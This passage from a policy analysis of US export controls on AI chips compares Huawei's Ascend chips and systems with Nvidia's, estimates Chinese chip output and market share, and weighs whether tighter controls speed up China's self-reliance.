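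To make switching easier, Huawei has published much of CANN as open-source code, and the 950 supports the programming style CUDA is based on. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report faults in CANN, so the software may well improve faster than the hardware.

### Huawei's chips and systems against Nvidia's

The 950DT was due in the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia's B300 has been on sale since 2025, and its Rubin chip was due in the second half of 2026.

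| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations a second, at 4 bits | 2,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |

The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic, and Rubin is more than seventeen times as fast. The gap in memory speed is smaller. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would give both the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chip could therefore be reasonable value for running finished models, but much poorer value for training new ones.

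Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system from that period, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips in one rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations a second, at 16 bits | about 300,000 | about 180,000 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Total memory speed | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
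| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |

Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast but uses nearly four times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per operation. This is less of a handicap in China than elsewhere, because electricity is plentiful there.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was due at the end of 2026 with up to 8,192 chips. On paper it matches about 1,200 B300s (17 racks), or fewer than seven racks of Rubin chips. Its actual speed will depend on the job. Any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but data crossing a SuperPoD passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how serious that congestion would be.

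Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The Straits Times reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the 960 will go on sale in 2027. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

### How much computing power Huawei makes

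Nvidia sold $12 billion worth of AI chips in China in 2024, twice as many chips as Huawei, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by the Financial Times and relayed by Benzinga. At about $12,000 per H20, that works out to about a million Nvidia chips and 500,000 Huawei chips. The market-research firm IDC counted more Huawei chips, about 640,000. Most were Ascend 910Bs, each with about a third of the computing power of an H100.

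For later years, the table compares Epoch AI's estimates with McGuire's, which include a "median" case and a deliberately generous one. The H100 equivalents are rough conversions by TPP, except for Epoch AI's own figure for 2026.

| Year | Source | Huawei chips | H100 equivalents | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Benzinga | 500,000 | 160,000 | 2 to 2.5 million |
| 2024 | IDC | 640,000 | 210,000 | 2 to 2.5 million |
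| 2025 | McGuire, median | 400,000 | 300,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2025 | McGuire, generous | 800,000 | 610,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 530,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | McGuire, median | 1 million | 630,000 | 6.75 million |
| 2026 | McGuire, generous | 2 million | 1.3 million | 6.75 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 5.9 million |

The Nvidia figure for 2024 comes from Jensen Huang's statement that the company would double its output to between 4 and 5 million chips in 2025, which implies 2 to 2.5 million in 2024. Those chips had the computing power of between 1.4 and 2.2 million H100s, depending on how many were H20s, so Huawei made between 7 and 15 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100 equivalents. Between 2024 and 2026, Huawei's output grew four- or fivefold, while Nvidia's grew at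 least tenfold.

Estimates of the number of Huawei chips vary even more widely than the table shows. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC later counted 812,000 shipped by Huawei alone. Both could be roughly right if Commerce meant chips that China could make from its own dies and IDC counted everything Huawei delivered, including chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. IDC may also count smaller cards that other analysts leave out.

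Some sources count dies instead of chips. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. Older forecasts were also lower because analysts assumed every chip needed HBM, which the 950PR does not.

McGuire, who argues for keeping the export controls, treats 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, but IDC's count suggests that it was about right. This makes little difference to McGuire's main conclusion, because even in the generous case Huawei makes only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

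IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 make Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for the year look slightly optimistic. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in those six months, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). It would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million, which is possible since the 950DT was due only at the end of the year. Other Chinese designers add less to the country's AI computing output than their sales suggest. Epoch AI attributes about 80 per cent of that output to Huawei, which would put the whole country at roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026.

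### Beijing's instructions to buyers

Chinese officials were urging large companies to buy Huawei's chips in 2024, and the pressure increased in 2025. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

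Most of these instructions are unpublished. Many of the computing centres that local governments built in 2025 were under "implicit directives" to buy Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). In July 2026, Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026) cited market sources who said that Beijing was directly pressing AI companies to use more local chips. Companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

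McGuire considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, just after Trump offered the H200, but Beijing was still holding back most H200s eleven months later, so it probably also wants to protect the market for Chinese chips. Reported orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards suggest that China's large internet companies are less keen on local chips than Beijing is.

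### The domestic share of the market

Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). IDC's later figures show a steady shift towards Chinese suppliers.

| Period | Total chips | Nvidia's share | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.7 million | about 70% | about 30% |
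| 2025 | 4 million | 55% | 41% |
| First half of 2026 | about 2 million | 34% | at least 47% |

The 47 per cent for 2026 is the sum of the shares of Huawei (28), T-Head (7), Cambricon (5), Kunlunxin (4) and Hygon (3). IDC tracks six more Chinese suppliers, so the full share is probably above half. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also reports a share above half. Analysts have since forecast that it will reach 90 per cent, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware). Unless the market shrinks, that would require far more memory than CXMT can now make.

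Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share in China "dropped to zero". ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei claims Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, although Huawei concedes that reliable figures for Nvidia are hard to find. IDC, by contrast, counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China over six months when Nvidia had almost no licensed sales there. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC does not say which products these were or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. The chips could be graphics cards that need no licence, old stock held by distributors, smuggled chips or a mixture.

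The shares are also based on the number of chips rather than their computing power. A 910C has five times the TPP of an H20, while a smuggled B200 has four and a half times the TPP of an Ascend 950. Without knowing which Nvidia chips IDC counted, nobody can tell whether Chinese suppliers' share of computing power is higher or lower than their share of chips. The market shares also exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

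### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several Chinese developers report that they have trained large models entirely on domestic chips:

- Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips in 2025.
- iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, trained its Spark X1 reasoning model on Huawei hardware.
- The state-owned operator China Telecom announced a model with a trillion parameters in 2024 that it had trained on Chinese chips.
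- Zhipu trained GLM-Image, which generates pictures, on Huawei servers and released it in January 2026.
- Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models, which interpret images, on more than 5,000 Kunlunxin chips.

Pangu Ultra shows that training on this scale is possible. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data, which for Pangu Ultra was 13.2 trillion:

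6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times the computation DeepSeek used to train V3, but only a ninth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders cannot easily check which chips a developer used, and Huawei has an interest in promoting its own.

Most of these developers also had unusual reasons to avoid Nvidia. Huawei, iFlytek and Zhipu are on the US Entity List, China Telecom is state-owned, and Baidu controls Kunlunxin. Companies with more choice have generally preferred Nvidia for their best models. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Alibaba has its own chip designer but trained its latest models on chips in South-East Asia.

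Chinese chips are more useful for running trained models than for training new ones. Huawei has concentrated on adapting models trained on Nvidia hardware to run on its Ascend chips, and designed the 950PR specifically to run trained models. A company that moves its chatbot to Ascend chips can keep its Nvidia chips for training.

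## Whether tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance

Critics of the export controls argue that each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chips. When BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, the US research firm Rhodium Group predicted in its note *All In* that critics would call the controls leaky and say they "may even accelerate China's chipmaking innovation". On 27 November 2026, AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* cited experts who said the latest restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term, which added to Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

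The New York Times report on the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is less direct evidence on this question. According to The Hitavada and Anadolu Ajansı, it describes a campaign to get round the controls, but neither account includes a forecast of how the controls will affect Chinese chip production. Anadolu Ajansı quotes Alex Joske, a specialist on Chinese intelligence, as saying that the minister, Chen Yixin, is signalling to the party leadership and his own staff that AI competition with the United States is a long-term top priority. This supports the view that Beijing already felt threatened before November. But the ministry reportedly helps companies obtain foreign chips, so it presumably doesn't think Chinese ones are good enough yet.

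The critics' argument has four steps:

- Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia's chips order Chinese ones instead.
- Chinese chipmakers spend the extra revenue on research and new factories.
- More developers use Chinese chips, find the faults in the software and help to fix them.
- The Chinese government spends more because it fears losing access to foreign technology altogether.

All four could happen without China making many more chips, because a factory that is already running at full capacity can't fill extra orders.

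### Where the lost demand goes

Leading Chinese developers of large language models have indicated they will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster because of the new limits on remote access. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* cites a report by the Chinese brokerage Orient Securities for this. Signed orders would be better evidence, since Chinese companies have political reasons to praise domestic chips and brokerages have reasons to be optimistic about them.

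Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows what some developers stand to lose. It got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, which were vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. These details come from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, as retold in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), a newsletter by the investor Michael Parekh.

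Suppliers are also going further than the rule requires. The rule still lets a data centre rent 333 B200s to Chinese companies without a data-centre licence. But sellers of Nvidia chips have told some cloud companies they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the new licence list. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

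US companies showed the same kind of caution after earlier controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. A rule can therefore shift much more demand than its text implies.

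SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 240,000 chips for three years. Chinese companies have probably lost access to fewer chips than that, because B200s probably rent for more than $2 an hour and some of the business may not have involved Chinese customers.

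Huawei will not get all of the lost demand either. Chinese companies can still rent from many small, separate sites if they find willing suppliers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules.

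Smuggling is another alternative, and it may be larger than earlier estimates suggested. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. A GB200 rack uses about 145 kilowatts for 72 chips, or about 2 kilowatts each, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 of them. Their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. China records where the goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the difference includes servers that travel through a third country. Many of these are ordinary servers that need no licence, but the average price of those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia was between $350,000 and $450,000, which fits AI servers much better than ordinary ones. The trade figures are good evidence that smuggling is large, but they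 can't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which also rests on private data.

### What Chinese companies did with more or less revenue

Huawei's accounts show that a Chinese company's research budget need not rise and fall with its revenue, even if sales help pay for research. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. The next year Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business, but its research spending rose slightly. By contrast, Cambricon, an AI chip designer that has been on the Entity List since December 2022, saw its sales grow enormously when Chinese buyers turned to local chips.

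| Company and period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | 891 | 142 |
| Huawei, 2021 | 637 | 143 |
| Huawei, 2024 | 862 | 180 |
| Cambricon, first half of 2024 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Cambricon, first half of 2025 | 2.9 | 0.46 |

Cambricon's revenue grew more than fortyfold in a year, while its research spending hardly changed. Six months is too short to rule out a later increase, and the company had been spending far more on research than it earned, so the new sales may at least have kept it in business. Huawei seems to have decided that research was essential to its survival and paid for it with money from its other businesses. Its behaviour supports the critics in a different way from the one they usually describe, because it suggests that losing access to foreign technology can make a company invest more even while its sales fall.

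Neither case shows what these companies would have done without controls. The AI boom would have increased demand for their chips anyway, and Beijing subsidised the industry and told companies to buy from it during the same years. Since the controls affected the whole industry, there is no obvious group of unaffected Chinese chipmakers to compare them with. Patent counts would not settle this either, because a company can file more patents without making more or better chips.

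### Software, and what is different about rented chips

The software step is the most convincing part of the argument because it doesn't depend on new factories. DeepSeek got about 60 per cent of the H100's performance from Huawei's 910C, which is rated at 76 per cent. If better software closed that gap, each chip would do more work:

0.76 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.27

If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026, a 27 per cent gain would be equivalent to making about 400,000 more. That is an upper limit, since some of the gap may come from the hardware, and the newer Ascend 950 may perform differently.

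Remote access has probably slowed this kind of improvement. A company that could not buy Nvidia's chips for a data centre in Shanghai could rewrite its software for Huawei's chips, or it could rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia and rewrite very little. Many companies rented, and more of them moved their training abroad after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The ban on shipments therefore moved some of the demand abroad, where Nvidia still supplied the chips. Engineers at the companies that rented kept writing for CUDA and reporting its faults to Nvidia.

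The November 2026 rule makes it much harder for Chinese companies to use AI chips in overseas data centres. For each chip those companies lose, it may therefore push more developers towards Huawei than the shipment controls did. These developers would be unusually useful to Huawei, because a team that trains a large model on thousands of chips for weeks will find failures that a company running a small chatbot never encounters. According to Yicai Global, Orient Securities reports that Chinese model developers and chip designers are already moving beyond compatibility checks to optimising hardware and software together.

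The effect may be slow to appear, however. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. They could stay under the rule's threshold by spreading the finished models over many small sites. Huawei would benefit less from this arrangement, because its chips are better at running models than at training them. Companies that move training to China will probably use whatever Nvidia chips they have there first, and turn to Huawei for training only when those run out.

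### Whether Beijing was already pushing as hard as it could

Tighter controls can't make the Chinese government try harder if it is already doing everything possible. Much of its effort predates the controls. The state set up its three national chip funds five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, which suggests an ordinary planning cycle more than a series of emergency responses. But the second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second, so the US measures of 2019 and 2022 may have affected the amounts.

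Liu reported that by July 2026 industry players thought the replacement of foreign chips had been building for years. Private spending was rising too. Alibaba's capital expenditure grew by 60 per cent to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the July to September 2026 quarter, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). In September its chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. Alibaba made these investments before BIS released the rule, so the rule did not cause them. The company has since warned that the restrictions could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

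Still, Beijing could have done more to promote Chinese chips. It pressed companies to buy them and held back most imports of Nvidia's H200, but it let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent use Nvidia chips abroad. A ban would have damaged the country's best AI developers. Washington has now closed much of that route, so Chinese officials can expect more demand for Huawei's chips without taking the blame for the harm to Chinese companies.

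### More orders, the same factories

Whether that demand leads to more chips depends on what limits production. Huawei has admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and CXMT is starting HBM production even though most of its output fails. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, an industry analyst said that even Chinese AI chip designers with enough orders may have to reconsider when, and on what scale, they can get manufacturing capacity.

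Investors seem to agree that factories are scarcer than customers. On 30 November, shares in a lithography equipment maker, a packaging company and a packaging materials supplier each rose by the 20 per cent daily limit, Yicai Global reports. Five days earlier, shares in the chip designers Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX had fallen to their lowest prices since listing. The new foundry checks probably explain part of this difference, because several Chinese AI chip designers had still been using Samsung and TSMC, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). Biren and Enflame, another designer, say they now use Chinese suppliers.

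A simple example shows what happens when production can't grow. Suppose Chinese factories can make 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year, and customers have already ordered 1.8 million. Chinese companies then lose the 53,000 rented chips in the three large contracts that reporters have described. If all of these are B200s, each has 4.5 times the computing power of an Ascend 950, so the companies order about 240,000 Chinese chips to replace them:

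| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered | 1,800,000 | 2,040,000 |
| Chips made | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Orders left unfilled | 300,000 | 540,000 |

Chinese companies have lost computing power equal to about 120,000 H100s and have gained none to replace it. ByteDance may outbid a smaller company for the available chips, but that does not increase China's total supply.

If the chips cost $20,000 each and the shortage raises prices by 10 per cent, Chinese chipmakers would earn an extra $3 billion a year. That would matter less to them than to a start-up, because the industry already has access to a $47 billion state fund and still lacks machines and memory. Extra orders wouldn't help chipmakers learn faster either, because they learn by making chips and are already making as many as they can.

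### If production can grow

In this scenario, the makers can obtain more machines and HBM, and they expand in response to the longer queue. After two years, they can make 120,000 more chips a year than they otherwise would have. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so each year's extra chips add the equivalent of 60,000 H100s. The table shows the effect on the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of each year, in H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that rented computing power would have grown by half each year without US restrictions.

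| Year | Added by extra Chinese chips | Net effect if renting had stayed level | Net effect if renting had grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −120,000 | −120,000 |
| 2 | 0 | −120,000 | −180,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | −60,000 | −210,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 0 | −285,000 |
| 5 | 180,000 | +60,000 | −428,000 |

China becomes more self-reliant in both cases, since it makes 120,000 more chips a year from the third year. But Chinese companies come out ahead only if the rented computing power would have stayed level. If it would have grown by half each year, they fall further behind. Such growth is quite plausible, because Nvidia's total output of computing power grew at least tenfold between 2024 and 2026. The result would be better for China if its chipmakers expanded faster, or expanded every year instead of once.

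Some investors expect much faster growth. A fund manager told Yicai Global that, according to market expectations, monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 could rise from tens of thousands of chips to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand. The low end of that range is close to the total of about 95,000 AI chips a month that Huawei already shipped in the first half of 2026. At 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year, Huawei would need far more Chinese memory or a new supply from abroad.

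### Controls on machines

Controls on AI chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much Huawei can sell them. The two kinds of control are easy to confuse because BIS has often tightened them together, as it did in October 2023.

According to Rhodium Group, BIS extended its controls that year to ASML's NXT:1970Ci machine. The Dutch government had required licences only from the NXT:2000i onwards, a model two generations newer and more precise. Chinese factories that print a layer in several passes need that precision to line up each pass. Rhodium Group thought SMIC might eventually make AI processors with the older machines if it accepted high costs and a low yield, which is roughly what has happened since.

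Controls on chipmaking machines can also speed up self-reliance. Chinese factories responded by buying the foreign machines they still could. According to the industry association SEMI, spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, although much of this was for older types of chips. Chinese machine makers also gained customers, because a factory that fears losing its American supplier will accept a worse Chinese machine. Revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese machine maker, doubled over the same two years, from 14.7 billion to 29.8 billion yuan.

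ASML's EUV machine is the hardest to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China might not have tried to build one so soon if it could have bought ASML's. Yet it will have gone at least a decade without the machines that TSMC has used since 2019, so the controls have probably sped up China's work on EUV while holding back its chips.

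Huawei would therefore benefit most from controls on chips alone, because it would face no foreign competition for customers and could buy whatever machines it needed to serve them. With strict controls on machines and memory as well, much of the new demand goes unfilled.

The foundry checks in the November 2026 rule could push some Chinese phone-chip designers towards SMIC, which would give it more revenue and a stronger reason to expand. But SMIC's advanced wafers are scarce, and each one it uses for phone processors is one fewer for Ascend chips. The checks could therefore make China more self-reliant in chips generally but reduce its output of AI chips for a year or two.

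### The case for selling more

Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November, is the best-known supporter of selling more chips to China. The case for these sales holds even if they only delay China's self-reliance. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip doesn't need a Huawei chip for the same job, and its engineers keep working with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If relations get worse, Washington can stop the sales, and the company will then have to rewrite the software it has built up over years.

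Those who want stricter controls reply that Beijing decides how many American chips to let in, as it has done with the H200. It can admit enough to cover what Huawei cannot supply and turn the rest away. In that case, American chips add to China's computing power without taking many orders from Huawei, and Chinese companies depend on them only as much as Beijing allows.

Supporters of sales reply, fairly, that Beijing has to hold back imports because large Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. The order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards suggests that these companies will buy American chips when they can. Huawei's shortage of capacity is also temporary. If it ends in 2029, Huawei will have spare chips, but it will have enough customers ready to use them only if Chinese developers have spent the previous three years on its software instead of CUDA.

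Their argument is stronger for renting chips to Chinese companies than for selling them chips. Chinese customers of a data centre in Johor used CUDA, Beijing did not stop them, and the owner could cut them off within minutes. The chips also stayed outside China, so the Chinese military could not seize them. If the aim is to make Chinese companies depend on American technology, it is odd that the United States allows sales of the H200, which Beijing mostly blocks, and has restricted the rentals that Beijing accepted.

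However, a customer that loses access to rented chips keeps the models it has already trained. Cutting off Moonshot in 2027 would not take Kimi K3 away from it, so renting gives Washington influence only over future models.

Supporters of sales also point to the cost to American companies. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected US suppliers lost a combined $130 billion or so in stock-market value, and that their profitability and employment fell. The cost to Nvidia is small for now, because it makes few licensed sales to China and can sell to customers elsewhere as long as they are waiting for chips.

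### The case for restricting more

Those who would restrict more start from the size of the gap. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November 2026 rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show why access to Nvidia's chips matters so much to that lead:

23,000,000 H100 equivalents made by Nvidia × 4% = 920,000

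That is slightly more than the 880,000 that Huawei is expected to make in the whole year. If Chinese companies could buy, rent or smuggle just 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, they would gain as much new computing power as Huawei can give them. The controls would have to make Huawei double its production to offset the loss of that 4 per cent. On this view, the controls are worthwhile even if they greatly increase self-reliance, because the increase replaces only part of the computing power they take away.

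Their opponents object that this comparison covers only one year. They say losing the Nvidia chips sets China back once, whereas a new Chinese factory produces chips every year and its engineers keep improving. Once China has its own supply, Washington also loses the ability to threaten it with new controls. Huawei could then sell chips abroad, perhaps to Malaysia or Brazil, where American chips now need a licence. Those sales are some way off, since Huawei can't meet demand at home.

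Supporters of tighter controls can answer that Nvidia's chips also improve every year, and that the gap in total computing power has been growing while China became more self-reliant. A country's share of the world's computing power can fall even as it makes more of the chips it uses.

The quality of a country's models depends on more than computing power. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that if Chinese developers could no longer do this, the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from between three and six, according to Parekh's account of a report in The Information. The estimate does not measure the effect of chip controls. Anyone who attributes a wider gap in 2027 to the November 2026 rule will first have to separate the rule's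 effect from that of American companies' measures against distillation.

The value of the delay depends on when advanced AI will matter most. If the next two or three years are decisive, the computing power that Chinese companies lose now matters more than the factories they may gain by 2030. Those factories are a greater concern if the competition lasts for decades. But in that case it is also important that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold, because they determine how soon Huawei can fill the orders it gains from the controls on chips.
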